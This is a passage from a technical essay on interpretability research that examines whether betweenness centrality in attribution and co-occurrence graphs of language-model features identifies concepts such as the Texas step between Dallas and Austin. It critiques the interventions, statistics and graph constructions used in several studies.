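- Inhibiting state had little effect on the answer, with "Austin" still at 91%.

The answer therefore depends on the Texas features, and the shortcut alone doesn't preserve it. This is evidence that Texas is necessary, but a factor of −2 both removes the features and pushes the model away from Texas in a way that wouldn't normally happen.

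Inhibition is also a fairly easy test to pass, because damaging many parts of a model will lower the probability of the right answer. In *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, Birardi and Paulo (2025) used four kinds of two-step question to compare labelled groups of features in Gemma-2-2B, a small model, with random sets of the same size and the same spread across layers. For three of the four kinds, intervening on the random sets suppressed the original answer more than intervening on the labelled groups did. But intervening on the random sets rarely switched the model to the intended new answer.

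### Replacing Texas

A test that swaps Texas for another place is much harder to pass by accident. Lindsey and colleagues ran a matching prompt about Oakland and identified its California features. Then, on the Dallas prompt, they inhibited the Texas features and activated the California ones. They did the same with four other places.

| Replacement for Texas | City in the matching prompt | Strength of the new features | New answer |
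|---|---|---|---|
| California | Oakland | 2× | Sacramento (97%) |
| Georgia | Savannah | 2× | Atlanta (78%) |
| British Columbia | Vancouver | 8× | Victoria (92%) |
| China | Shanghai | 8× | Beijing (66%) |
| Byzantine Empire | Thessaloniki | 8× | Constantinople (93%) |

Each time, the model gave the capital of the new place even though the prompt still contained "Dallas". Changing the place features is therefore enough to change the answer, at least while the rest of the prompt stays the same. The answer also depends on the capital features, since the model stopped naming a capital when the researchers inhibited them. The three places that needed the higher strength are not US states, and Lindsey and colleagues suggest that these places' features may fit less naturally into the circuit for this prompt.

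### How much of the effect passes through Texas

Mediation is the part of an effect that passes through a given node. To define it here, let Y(c, m) be the logit of "Austin" when the prompt names the city c but the state features have the values they would have for the city m. The total effect of writing "Dallas" instead of "Oakland" is

Y(Dallas, Dallas) − Y(Oakland, Oakland).

It has two parts:

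- mediated by the state features: Y(Dallas, Dallas) − Y(Dallas, Oakland)
- by other routes: Y(Dallas, Oakland) − Y(Oakland, Oakland)

The two parts always add up to the total. Starting instead from the Oakland prompt and inserting the Texas features may give a different mediated part, unless the model is linear.

Mediation differs from the effect of removing a feature. Hanna and colleagues define a feature's total effect as the change in the model's performance, through all routes, from setting the feature to zero. The total effect of Texas includes whatever the state features contributed to Texas, so it can exceed the part that comes from Dallas.

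The swap to California approximately measures Y(Dallas, Oakland). An exact measurement would turn the Texas features off and give the California features the same activation as in the Oakland prompt. The experiment used factors of −2 and 2 instead, so we can't calculate from it what share of the effect Texas normally mediates. But inhibiting the Dallas features turns off the Texas features, and changing the Texas features changes the answer, which is strong evidence that Texas is an intermediary.

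### Problems with the interventions

A cross-layer feature writes to many layers. Adding its output at each of them while the model runs could count its effect twice, because later layers' outputs may already reflect changes made at earlier ones. Lindsey and colleagues avoid this with constrained patching, a method from Ameisen and colleagues. It computes the changed MLP outputs in advance, holds them fixed up to a chosen layer and then recomputes the outputs of later MLPs.

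The drawback is that direct effects up to that layer must agree with the graph, because the graph and the experiment use the same fixed weights. If the graph has a strong edge from Dallas to Texas, inhibiting Dallas will weaken Texas almost automatically. Effects further downstream are more informative, and Lindsey and colleagues rely most on changes in the model's output. Ameisen and colleagues say they typically tried several layers and used the one with the largest effect, which makes a positive result more likely.

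Steering strengths outside the normal range are another problem. Ameisen and colleagues often had to set features to negative values to change the output, and to add new features at well above their typical activation. They suspect that their interventions capture only part of each mechanism. If so, the rest, perhaps in error nodes, would keep supporting the original answer. Strong steering can overcome this, but it may put the model in a state that never occurs in normal use. In the experiments by Birardi and Paulo, most successful swaps used strengths near 2.4 or 6.9. Weaker steering could leave the original answer in place, and stronger steering sometimes disrupted the text. When their default strength of 20 failed, they searched for one that worked, so their success rates describe the best setting they found.

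A weak effect can be misleading too. When researchers ablate a feature, previously inactive parts of the model may become active and make up for some of the loss. Near-duplicate features can also compensate, so removing one of several Texas features might barely change the answer even if the group is essential. Intervening on the whole group avoids this problem, but it doesn't reveal which members matter.

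### The same step in other models

Lindsey and colleagues selected their case studies from successes, and their graphs gave them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. But replications suggest the Texas step was not a lucky find. In *Collaborating on Circuits, New Graph Features, and a Fellowship Opportunity*, Lin (2025) steered the same circuit in Gemma-2-2B. Suppressing Texas produced "Albany", suppressing "capital" produced "Texas", and adding a California feature produced "Sacramento". The five-organisation review by Lindsey and colleagues discusses a similar prompt and also describes shortcuts in Gemma that go straight from Dallas to Austin.

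Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, tested 100 such questions on Gemma-2-2B, half with a US state as the middle step and half with a country. They had a language model group the features using short descriptions of each. It found a group for the middle step in 97 cases, and in two of the other three it missed features that were present. Setting the group to zero lowered the probability of the right answer, and doubling it raised the probability. These changes are much milder than factors of −2 and 8, so this is probably the best evidence that the middle step matters under fairly normal conditions.

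The step doesn't seem to be a product of transcoders either. In *ADAG*, a paper on describing attribution graphs automatically, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) note that earlier work on Llama 3.1 8B found very similar two-step circuitry using MLP neurons as the nodes.

Birardi and Paulo tried swaps between all 50 US states and redirected the answer to the intended capital in 72.8% of 2,450 pairs, compared with 0.7% for random sets of features. They also let attention patterns change during the swap, so the result depended less on the graph's assumptions. However, the experiment doesn't test the middle step alone, because a swap could include the city and answer features as well as the state features, and it counted as a success if any combination worked.

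### What betweenness gives on the Dallas graph

No one appears to have published a betweenness calculation on this graph. The closest work counts motifs (small wiring patterns) in a graph for the same prompt. But one can calculate the score by hand for the simplified diagram in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. For this calculation, the nodes are the six supernodes and the output, and each edge described above has length 1.

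Texas scores 2.5, "say a capital" scores 2, "say Austin" scores 0.5, and the others score zero. Texas gets one point for linking state to "say Austin" and another for linking state to the output. It gets only half a point for linking Dallas to the output, because the path through "say Austin" is just as short.

So Texas ranks first, but largely for the wrong reason. Four fifths of its score comes from the state features, which hardly affected the answer when the researchers inhibited them. For the pair that matters, Dallas and the output, Texas only ties with "say Austin". It would score zero on this pair if the full graph had even a weak direct edge from Dallas to the output. The diagram leaves out weak edges, so we can't tell from it whether one exists.

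"Say Austin" has the lowest score of the three, although it does the most to join two concepts. It receives input from both Texas and "say a capital", and it weakens when researchers inhibit either one. Its score is low because both inputs also have direct edges to the output. However, it isn't clearly a group of binding features, because one member is active on various landmarks in central Texas and may not depend on the idea of a capital.

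If edge lengths depend on weights, the strength of the shortcut matters. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Dallas supplies half of the Texas group's activation, Texas adds 0.6 to the logit of "Austin", and the shortcut, a single edge from Dallas to the output, adds 0.1. Dallas then adds 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 through Texas, out of a total of 0.4, so Texas mediates 75% of Dallas's effect on the logit.

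With −log lengths, the route through Texas is the shortest if the direct edge is weaker than 0.3, so Texas gets credit whenever it mediates more than half of the effect, which is a sensible rule. With 1/weight lengths, the route through Texas has a length of 2 + 1.67 = 3.67, and a direct edge is shorter if its weight is above about 0.27. If the direct edge had a weight of 0.28, Texas would score zero despite mediating 52% of the effect. Under either rule, Texas gets the same score whether it mediates 55% or 95% of the effect.

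### Duplicates and supernodes

These calculations treat Texas as one node, but the original graph has no such single node. Suppose instead that the group consists of six near-identical features. Each gets half of its activation from Dallas and adds 0.1 to the logit of "Austin", so the route through each carries 0.05, which is less than the direct edge's 0.1. Under the −log rule, all six features score zero, although together they mediate 75% of the effect. The 1/weight rule gives the same result, because each route has length 12 and the direct edge has length 10.

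Whether a concept's features score above zero can therefore depend on how finely the transcoder splits the concept. Under the −log rule, a single Texas feature would score 1, and two equal features would score 1/2 each. Three equal features would tie with the direct edge and score 1/4 each, and four or more would score 0.

Real graphs split concepts much more finely than this. Birardi and Paulo's graph for the Dallas prompt has 1,182 features, and their method groups 458 of them into only eight supernodes.

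Duplicates can also form a chain. Many models repeatedly strengthen a signal as it passes through the layers, and if each layer has its own transcoder, the graph may show a similar feature at every stage. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", Ameisen and colleagues found a path of length seven made entirely of Copenhagen features. A cross-layer transcoder reduced them all to features in the first layer. Features in the middle of such a chain gain betweenness just by lying between copies of themselves.

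Merging duplicates into a supernode can solve both problems. Ameisen and colleagues calculate the edge from a source group S to a target group T as

A(S→T) = Σ f(t) · [Σ A(s→t)] / Σ f(t),

where the inner sum runs over the features s in S and the outer sums run over the features t in T. Here f(t) is the fraction of t's input that comes from outside its own group. The formula adds up the contributions of the sources and averages over the targets. In the example, the six edges of 0.1 into the output add up to 0.6, and the six edges of 0.5 from Dallas average 0.5. The route through Texas again carries 0.3, and Texas gets its point back.

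Merging can also create routes that the original graph doesn't have. Suppose a Texas group has two features. One gets half of its activation from Dallas but has no effect on the output, while the other gets nothing from Dallas but adds 0.6 to the output. Dallas doesn't influence the output through either feature. But if both have the same f(t), the merged graph has an edge of 0.25 from Dallas to the group and an edge of 0.6 from the group to the output, which together form a route carrying 0.15.

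Grouping features can create loops. In the Copenhagen example, the per-layer graph shows Copenhagen and Denmark features strengthening each other in turn over successive layers. Merging the Copenhagen features into one node and the Denmark features into another would produce edges in both directions, which would invalidate calculations that assume the graph has no loops.

A more basic difficulty is that someone who has labelled a group of features "Texas" has already found the middle step, so betweenness adds little to the discovery. Patel and colleagues found the middle step from feature descriptions alone, without using the graph's edges to form the groups. Arora and colleagues' method could avoid this problem because it forms groups before labelling them. It groups features that respond to the same input tokens and have similar effects on the possible outputs, although a researcher still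 chooses the number of groups. Calculating betweenness on these groups would test the proposal more fairly.

Birardi and Paulo tested a different graph-based score, a feature's total influence on the output, on the Dallas case. They amplified features from the Dallas graph to try to make the model answer "Austin" to questions about cities in the 49 other states. Their automatically labelled groups of features succeeded for 40 states, a human's grouping of the Dallas graph for 38, and random features for none. Features chosen for their total influence succeeded for at most six, even with about 100 features per swap. Many of the most influential features are probably ones that any question about a state capital would activate, so swapping them between two such questions would change little.

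## Bridges in graphs of features that occur together

In 2024, Owen Parsons made an early attempt to compare the betweenness of features with the effect of intervening on them. Parsons computed betweenness for features of GPT-2 Small, then steered those features to see which ones the model relied on. The edges in Parsons's graph were correlations between features, whereas an edge in an attribution graph is the influence of one feature on another.

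This small exploratory study was the final project for a course on AI alignment and used less than $10 of computing. Parsons doesn't think it shows the results are robust or reproducible. But Parsons did find a link between betweenness and causal effect, and its strength and possible causes are worth examining.

### A test on sports facts

The prompts had the form "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", with names from a list of the highest-paid athletes. GPT-2 Small's top answer was the right sport for only 57% of the athletes, and Parsons focused on the prompts it answered correctly.

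The nodes were features from a sparse autoencoder on the residual stream at layer 7. For each prompt, Parsons gave feature i the attribution score

a(i) · (d(i) · g),

where a(i) is the feature's activation, d(i) is its decoder vector, and g is the gradient of the difference between the logits of the correct sport and an incorrect one. The score estimates how much the feature contributes to the right answer. It describes one feature at a time and doesn't measure any feature's influence on another.

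Parsons kept the 175 features that had a non-zero score on all 100 prompts, calculated the correlation between each pair's scores across the prompts, and drew an undirected edge wherever it was 0.7 or higher. An algorithm then divided the graph into clusters with many edges inside them and few between them. In the four clusters with at least ten features, Parsons steered the features negatively, one at a time and at eight strengths, and checked whether the probability of the correct sport fell further for features with higher centrality.

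| Steering strength | Predicted probability at zero betweenness | Slope for betweenness, divided by strength | R² for betweenness | Adjusted p for betweenness | R² for degree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.348 | −0.51 | 0.097 | 0.098 | 0.029 |
| 1 | 0.352 | −0.52 | 0.106 | 0.070 | 0.032 |
| 2 | 0.355 | −0.54 | 0.117 | 0.049 | 0.034 |
| 5 | 0.354 | −0.58 | 0.144 | 0.014 | 0.038 |
| 10 | 0.316 | −0.50 | 0.150 | 0.013 | 0.031 |
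| 20 | 0.111 | −0.14 | 0.070 | 0.259 | 0.018 |
| 30 | 0.017 | −0.01 | 0.007 | above 0.5 | 0.000 |
| 40 | 0.004 | −0.001 | 0.002 | above 0.5 | 0.003 |

Betweenness predicted the damage at strengths 2, 5 and 10, with p-values below 0.05 after correction for multiple tests. Degree, the number of neighbours a feature has, didn't predict it significantly at any strength.

### How strong the link is

At strength 10, betweenness accounted for 15% of the variation between features (a correlation of about −0.39). The predicted probability of the correct sport was 31.6% after steering a feature with zero betweenness and about 22% after steering one with a betweenness of 0.02, which was towards the high end in at least one cluster. This difference would be substantial if further tests confirmed it.

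The reported R² and p-values are consistent with a sample of about 64 features. For a sample that size, a 95% confidence interval for R² runs from roughly 2% to 33%, and the true uncertainty is larger because features in the same cluster aren't independent. The p-values also seem to be corrected for eight tests, one for each strength. Correcting for the eight tests of degree as well would double the p-values, to 0.026 at strength 10 and 0.098 at strength 2.

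The slope divided by the steering strength barely changes from 0.1 to 10, so steering ten times as strongly had roughly ten times the effect. The first five rows of the table are therefore close to one result measured five times, and the low strengths only narrowly miss significance. At strengths of 30 and 40, steering almost any feature destroyed the model's ability to answer, which left no differences to predict. The table therefore doesn't show that betweenness matters only at middle strengths. The choice of strengths is less of a problem than it first appears, but the three significant results shouldn't count as three confirmations.

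A bigger problem is that Parsons appears to have pushed every feature by the same amount, however active it was. The result therefore measures how sensitive the answer is to a push in each feature's direction, and a feature that normally contributes very little could still have a large effect. For small pushes, this sensitivity depends mainly on d(i) · g, which is also part of the attribution score that Parsons used to build the graph. Showing that betweenness adds something would require comparing it with d(i) · g as a predictor of the steering effect, and Parsons reports no such comparison.

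### What a path means within one layer

All 175 features belong to the same layer, and the autoencoder calculates them in parallel from the same residual stream. None of them can affect another, so a path through the graph can't be a route along which the model passes information. This rules out, for features in a single layer, Parsons's suggestion that features with high betweenness may control the flow of information. Parsons also suggests that these features may act as bridges between functional groups, which would require the clusters to be functional groups. Another of Parsons's experiments gives some evidence that they aren't, because steering up to four features from the same cluster did no more damage than steering the same number from different clusters.

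An edge in this graph means only that two features' scores rise and fall together. Every score on a prompt uses the same gradient g, so a large gradient tends to increase the size of all the scores at once. Parsons found a group of very strongly correlated features that may be an example of this. Neuronpedia's automatic descriptions link one to preheating ovens and using cast-iron cookware, and another to social issues and equality. On the ten prompts whose scores Parsons lists, the cookware feature's score is between 1.3 and 1.7 times the other's, and both change sign on the same prompt. The cookware feature has 34 neighbours and a betweenness of 0.0197. Its description may well be wrong, but whatever the feature represents, its position in the graph is poor evidence that it connects two ideas about sport.

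Correlations also follow a rule that affects which features end up in between. If feature M has correlations r(A,M) and r(M,B) with two other features, the correlation between A and B must be at least

r(A,M) · r(M,B) − √((1 − r(A,M)²)(1 − r(M,B)²)).

If both correlations are 0.9, A and B must have a correlation of at least 0.62. If both are 0.7, the minimum drops to −0.02, so A and B can be unrelated. For instance, M's score may be the sum of two independent signals of equal size, one shared with A and the other with B. M then has a correlation of about 0.71 with each, just enough for two edges, and lies on the path between them. M could be a binding feature, but it could also be a feature with two unrelated meanings, like the neuron for cats and cars.

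Betweenness in such a graph also depends heavily on the cut-off. Every edge weight is between 0.7 and 1, so a path with one edge is always shorter than a path with two, and a path with two is always shorter than a path with three, whether the software uses the correlation or its inverse as the length. The scores therefore depend mostly on which edges exist, and the rule for converting weights to lengths matters much less than in an attribution graph. With 100 prompts, a pair of features whose true correlation is 0.7 would typically have a measured correlation between 0.58 and 0.79, so many edges near the cut-off are present or absent by chance. A single edge between two clusters can carry a large share of the shortest paths.

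In *Introduction to correlation networks*, a review covering fields from genetics to finance, Masuda, Boyd and colleagues (2023) warn that results are often sensitive to this threshold and that researchers have no agreed way to choose it. They also warn that correlation matrices are unreliable when there are fewer samples than nodes, as there are here. Researchers often remove indirect links by using partial correlations, which measure the association between two nodes after accounting for all the others. But the standard calculation needs at least as many samples as nodes, so Parsons would have needed more prompts or fewer features.

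Parsons worried that some of the strong correlations might be due to chance, because there were so many pairs. This is probably a minor issue, since the largest correlation among all the pairs would be only about 0.4 if the scores were pure noise with roughly normal distributions. Most of the strong correlations probably have a real cause, but the cause need not be a connection between the two features.

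The study is also limited because it included only features with a non-zero score on every prompt. A basketball feature would presumably be inactive on a prompt about a golfer, and so would be excluded. The attribution graph for the Michael Jordan prompt contains Jordan, sport and basketball features, but probably only the sport features could have appeared in Parsons's graph. Even a perfect measure of bridging therefore couldn't have found the features that lead from an athlete to a particular sport.

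### Betweenness when the causes are known

Simulations can test whether betweenness in a graph of associations finds causally important nodes, because the researcher decides what causes what. Dablander and Hinne (2019), in *Node centrality measures are a poor substitute for causal inference*, generated random directed graphs of 10 to 50 nodes without cycles and simulated 5,000 observations from each. They estimated an undirected network of partial correlations from the observations alone and calculated five centrality measures. They compared each node's centrality with its true causal effect on the nodes it directly influenced.

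In the smaller networks, the average rank correlation was between 0.3 and 0.5 for all measures. It fell as the networks became larger and denser, and for most measures it eventually became negative, though less so for betweenness. In most settings, the node with the highest betweenness was no more likely than a randomly chosen node to have the largest causal effect. Eigenvector centrality, which scores a node higher if its neighbours are important, did considerably better.

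Part of the reason is that an undirected network can't distinguish the start of a causal chain from its end. A node with many causes and no effects can look central because the method also adds edges between its causes. Parsons's correlation of 0.39 is about as strong as the typical correlation in the small simulated networks, where betweenness was a poor way to choose the most important node. The comparison is loose because Parsons measured effects on the model's answer. But the simulations were in some ways an easier test, since they had thousands of observations and nodes that actually influenced one another.

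### Corridors in a biology textbook

Parsons's graph covers one narrow task. *Domain-Filtered Knowledge Graphs from Sparse Autoencoder Features* (Winnicki, Gnanasekaran and Darve, 2026) applies a related idea to a whole textbook, *Concepts of Biology*, and reports concepts that bridge neighbouring topics. The features come from Gemma Scope, Google's public collection of sparse autoencoders for Gemma 2 models.

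They first narrow the collection to features for biological concepts. They compare how active each feature is in the biology book and in textbooks on world history and geology, and prefer features that are common in the biology book, more typical of it than of the other two, or concentrated in particular chapters. An automated judge then checks whether each remaining feature's concept is visible in example sentences and belongs to biology. This filtering removes features for punctuation and general textbook language, which would otherwise connect nearly everything. But preferring features concentrated in a few chapters may also remove some features that link distant chapters.

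The bridges come from a graph of co-occurrence. A feature counts as present in a sentence if its strongest activation there exceeds a threshold set for that feature. The weight of the edge between features a and b is their Jaccard index,

J(a,b) = (sentences with both) / (sentences with at least one).

If a appears in 100 sentences, b in 80, and both in 30, then J is 30/150, or 0.2. Dividing by the number of sentences with either feature stops very common features from having strong links to everything. Winnicki and colleagues keep only the edges to each feature's strongest neighbours. They also build versions of the graph that count features as occurring together when they appear in the same paragraph, subchapter or chapter.

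The size of this unit strongly affects how many links cross between topics. Links between features that belong mainly to different chapters have 13% of the total edge weight in the sentence graph and 77% in the chapter graph. A feature could easily be a bridge in one version of the graph and not in another. The topics also aren't far apart. Even in the sentence graph, the average distance between features from the same chapter is 83% of the distance between features from different chapters.

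Winnicki and colleagues show one example of a "bridge corridor", a chain of linked features between two regions of the graph, with a short phrase on each edge describing the relation. They give no rule for what counts as a bridge and calculate no betweenness scores. They also don't ablate or steer any features in the corridor, so it only describes the textbook and the features active on it.

One of their examples, given for a different purpose, shows how such a bridge can mislead. A feature described as "yellow" has an edge to a feature for national parks because many of the sentences with both features mention Yellowstone. If the yellow feature also had edges to features for other colours, the shortest path from colours to parks could run through it, and it would then have high betweenness because of a place name.

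### The separate graph between two layers

Winnicki and colleagues build a second graph that comes closer to describing what the model computes. It runs from autoencoder features at layer 20 to autoencoder features at layer 21, and a transcoder between the two layers supplies the edges. For a chosen sentence, the weight of the edge from a to b is

Σ [a present] · R(a,k) · t(k) · W(b,k) · [b present],

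summed over the sentence's tokens and the transcoder's features k. Here t(k) is the activation of transcoder feature k. R(a,k) is how well a's direction matches what k reads, and W(b,k) is how well what k writes matches b's direction, with negative matches set to zero. The brackets equal 1 if the feature is present and 0 if not.

A large weight shows that the conditions for a to influence b were in place. Unlike an attribution edge, it doesn't measure the influence itself, because it ignores how active a is and leaves out suppression. Winnicki and colleagues describe the graph as stronger than a correlation but not a literal account of causes in the model, and suggest attribution-based edges for future work.

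Betweenness can't identify bridges in this graph because every edge runs from layer 20 to layer 21. No feature has both an incoming and an outgoing edge, so every feature scores zero. In the simplified version for readers, a supernode with features from both layers could score above zero, but only because merging can create false routes, as in the Texas example.

### Shared neighbours and separate components

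A co-occurrence graph combines evidence from many inputs, so a path in it may not exist on any single input. Suppose features A, M and B are each present in 100 sentences. A and M share 40 sentences, M and B share 40 others, and A and B never occur together. Both J(A,M) and J(M,B) are 40/160, or 0.25, while J(A,B) is zero. M is then the only link between A and B, so the pair counts fully toward M's betweenness. But all three features are never active in the same sentence, so M can't have carried anything from A to B within one. An attribution graph avoids this particular error because all its edges come from a single run of the model.

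Even when all three features are active together, a common cause may explain it. Dablander and Hinne give the example of storks and babies, whose numbers are correlated, possibly because economic development affects both, but adding storks wouldn't produce more babies. For features, the subject of the text is an obvious common cause. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that features on the same topic form groups that activate together. When one document followed another, the features that usually accompanied a given feature were more active if the new document stayed on the same subject than if it changed subject. Randomly chosen features showed no such difference. A biology textbook moves from one subject to related ones, so features active in the passages between two topics will link those topics whether or not the model uses one to reach the other.

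Recording the order of layers doesn't solve this. *Analyzing how SAE features evolve across a forward pass* describes an earlier project that linked GPT-2 features across layers. The project found features that look like logical combinations of features in earlier layers, as one would expect of a binding feature. But it relied purely on statistical correlations, so such a feature might only be tracking the same words as the earlier ones.

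Clarke found in *SAE Latent Co-occurrence* that clusters of co-occurring features in GPT-2 Small became smaller and less common as the autoencoder became wider. Some bridges between clusters might therefore disappear in a wider autoencoder trained on the same model.

Correlation graphs can still find features that matter. Deng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models*, built one for Gemma 2 2B and tested it by intervention. They linked features in adjacent layers if their activations across the tokens of a prompt had a correlation above 0.9, removed features that are active on more than 1% of tokens in general text, and split the rest into connected components, meaning groups with no edges between them. Usually only two or three components had a large effect on the output when ablated. For questions about countries,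 these included one component for the country and another for the kind of fact. Ablating the China component and amplifying the Nigeria one made the model answer "Abuja" when asked for the capital of China. Swapping countries this way worked 96% of the time on average, and changing both the country and the kind of fact worked 90% of the time. The method did much worse when the task was to change the form of a verb, for example into the past tense. In those tasks, swapping one verb for another worked 48% of the time.

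Deng and colleagues tested whole components and didn't look for bridges. Betweenness on their graph couldn't have found the feature that joins "China" and "capital", because no path connects the two components, even though the model has to combine these concepts to answer "Beijing". The path is probably missing partly because the two sets of features are active on different words of the prompt, so their activations don't correlate. Removing the frequently active features may also have cut some links.

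## Analogies and distant concepts: does one feature join two ideas?

To complete "Fish is to water as bird is to", a model has to work out an unnamed relation from the first pair of words and apply it to a third. Some part of the model has to combine the relation with the new word, so analogies are a natural place to look for features that join ideas. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Analogical Reasoning in Gemma-2-2B* (Alagbe, Lawrence and colleagues, 2026) uses attribution graphs to look for the features responsible.

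### Five analogies in Gemma-2-2B

Three of their prompts begin "Paris is to France as" and continue with Berlin, Rome or Tokyo. The other two are "Doctor is to hospital as teacher is to" and the one about fish and birds. They used Neuronpedia to generate a graph for each prompt. After pruning, each graph had roughly 900 to 1,100 nodes and 22,000 to 39,000 edges. The paper describes the transcoder as cross-layer, but Neuronpedia lists it as a set of per-layer transcoders. The graphs may therefore contain chains of near-copies, like the Copenhagen features described earlier.

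Alagbe and colleagues counted how many of the five graphs each feature appeared in and recorded its influence score and activation, but they did not use betweenness. They found 180 features in all five graphs and 510 in at least three, although their breakdown of the 180 by layer adds up to only 50.

They then looked up Neuronpedia's automatic labels for the most common features. One feature in layer 5 is labeled "analogies", and one in layer 8 is labeled "analogies or comparisons". The paper describes these two, together with two comparison features in layers 5 and 9, as an analogy recognition hub. Earlier layers contain features for the word "to" and similar parts of the template. Some of the most common features have labels about program code and legal text, perhaps because they respond to formal, repetitive wording.

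Counting how many graphs a feature appears in favours features that represent what the prompts share, which here is mainly their form. A feature that joined the capital-city relation to Berlin might appear only in the Berlin graph, and this method would discard it. The "analogies" feature is active for both capitals and workplaces, which Alagbe and colleagues see as evidence of an abstract representation of relations. But because it is active for both, its presence can't determine which relation the model applies, and it may only mark the prompt as an analogy.

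### What suppressing the features did

Suppressing the "analogies" feature alone changed none of the five answers. Suppressing all four hub features together changed every answer.

| New word in the prompt | Normal answer | Probability | Answer without the four hub features | Strongest-path features needed individually |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Berlin | Germany | 97.3% | France | 1 of 9 |
| Rome | Italy | 97.4% | France | 4 of 10 |
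| Tokyo | Japan | 99.0% | France | 3 of 10 |
| teacher | school | 48.6% | be | 3 of 10 |
| bird | air | 11.7% | fish | 8 of 10 |

Alagbe and colleagues conclude that the four features together transfer the relation from the first pair to the second, and that without them the model falls back on the first pair's answer. This is possible, but the evidence is weaker than three matching results suggest. The three capital prompts differ in only one word, so getting "France" from all of them is close to making one observation three times. On the other two prompts, the model didn't give the first pair's answer ("hospital" or "water"). "France" is also the word that followed the previous "is to", so a model impaired by removing the features could produce it by copying.

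The experiment also lacks a suitable control. The researchers suppressed features away from the strongest paths, and this changed the answer in only one of the 12 tests they list. But they suppressed one feature at a time in those tests, and suppressing a single hub feature rarely changed the answer either. A fair comparison would suppress four other active features from the same layers at the same strength. This control matters because experiments by Birardi and Paulo showed that random groups of features can suppress an answer at least as well as meaningful ones.

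Suppressing a single template feature, a layer-0 feature for the word "to", had a larger effect than suppressing any of the hub features. It changed four of the five answers, and the model completed the Berlin prompt with "Berlin". So a feature can be necessary for an analogy without representing either the relation or the things it relates.

The last column of the table comes from the part of the study closest to betweenness. The researchers started at the output and repeatedly followed the strongest incoming edges backwards. They also traced paths forwards from the most influential tokens. They treated the features on all these paths as the backbone of the computation. All but one of the backbone features for the five prompts are in layer 16 or later, so none of the four hub features is on a backbone. If the hub features do transfer the relation, a search along the strongest paths missed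 them.

Being on a strong path also didn't make a feature necessary. In the Berlin graph, suppressing the feature with the strongest edge (+198) didn't change the answer. For another prompt, about a puppy and a cat, suppressing the whole backbone didn't change the answer either. These paths use raw edge weights, which depend on how active each feature is, so a method with better units might have chosen different features.

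Alagbe and colleagues also suggest that confident answers have more redundant paths, because the bird prompt has the lowest probability and the most necessary features. But among the other six prompts they tested, including the puppy prompt and another about capitals, lower confidence doesn't go with more necessary features.

Another experiment strengthened a backbone feature on altered prompts. A test succeeded if the model gave the original prompt's answer, which happened in five of 11 tests. In four of those five, the altered prompt kept the word that determines the answer. For example, one would expect "Germany" after "Madrid is to Spain as Berlin is to" even without strengthening the feature.

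The five prompts show that Gemma has features with analogy-related labels that are active on several kinds of analogy, but they are too few to show how general these features are. They also can't show that the features carry a relation, because the experiments never changed the relation while keeping the new word the same. One could do this by comparing "Paris is to France as Berlin is to" with "Paris is to French as Berlin is to", where the answer should be "German". If moving the hub features' activations from the second prompt into the first changed the answer from "Germany" to "German", that would be good evidence that they carry the relation, much as the Texas swap showed that the state features carry the state.

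### Betweenness in related work

No published study appears to have ranked the features of an attribution graph by betweenness to find links between concepts. In *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2025) calculate betweenness on attribution graphs, but they use it to detect mistakes. They made a graph for each step of written reasoning by Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, reduced it to a list of summary numbers, and trained a classifier on those numbers to distinguish wrong steps from correct ones. The numbers include the mean and maximum betweenness in each graph, but they don't identify which feature had the highest score.

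On arithmetic problems, the classifier gave a randomly chosen wrong step a higher error score than a randomly chosen correct one 92.5% of the time. This fell to 90.9% without the measures of the graph's shape, which include betweenness, and to 88.3% without the measures of influence and activation. These results suggest that betweenness adds little to the simpler measures for detecting errors, though the experiment didn't test betweenness separately. Zhao and colleagues also corrected one arithmetic mistake by setting a multiplication feature to zero, but they found that feature through its unusually high activation.

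*Why Retrieval-Augmented Generation Fails* (2026), a study of models that answer questions from retrieved documents, uses other centrality measures for the nodes of an attribution graph, including each node's number of connections and its PageRank. A node's PageRank is high when high-scoring nodes point to it. These measures, too, are inputs to an analysis of whole graphs.

Researchers have used betweenness to study links between concepts in other kinds of graph, and the high-scoring nodes are often common or general items. In *Comparing intermittency and network measurements of words and their dependency on authorship* (2011), the nodes are words in books. Frequent words tend to have high betweenness, but words of similar frequency can have very different scores, and some words connect distinct groups of concepts. *Data-driven Coreference-based Ontology Building* (2024) uses betweenness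 as a measure of generality to decide which of two linked concepts is broader, but common nodes for specific entities had misleadingly high scores.

The edges in those graphs don't represent influence inside a model, so the results may not carry over. They do suggest comparing a high-scoring feature with others that are active equally often. If its score is typical for that frequency, the score is probably high because the feature is common, not because it forms a special connection.

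Researchers could also search for unexpected connections without using centrality. Patel and colleagues automatically labelled groups of features in graphs for 200 Wikipedia prompts, then had a language model choose which graphs people should examine.

### What truthfulness and reasoning share

Another approach is to take two concepts and look for features that contribute to both. In *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) developed a way to make an attribution graph for a concept inside the model. They first train a linear probe, a direction θ in the residual stream that distinguishes texts with the concept from texts without it. They then trace influence back from the probe's score for an activation x, which is θᵀx, whereas an ordinary attribution graph starts from the logits of likely next tokens.

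The starting point of an attribution graph strongly affects which features appear in it. For toxicity in Gemma-2-2B, ablating the features found only in the probe's graph reduced the average probe score from 102.5 to 41.3 without changing the most likely next token on any prompt. Ablating the features found only in the ordinary graph changed that token on every prompt but left the average score at 101.8. An ordinary graph can therefore omit many features that contribute to a concept inside the model, and betweenness can't find features that are missing from the graph.

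Palit and colleagues also compared the graphs for truthfulness and reasoning, the two most closely related concepts in their study. The truthfulness probe distinguishes true statements from false ones, and the reasoning probe distinguishes questions that require several facts from those that require one. For each pair of layers, they calculated the Jaccard index of the two sets of features, which is 0 for no overlap and 1 for identical sets.

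The average index stayed below 0.07. It was highest when both probes were in early layers (up to about layer 7) or both in late layers (from about layer 16). In the final layers, about 460 features per prompt appeared only in the reasoning graph and about 250 only in the truthfulness graph, while fewer than 40 appeared in both. Palit and colleagues think the features shared in early layers probably respond to syntax or other general properties of text.

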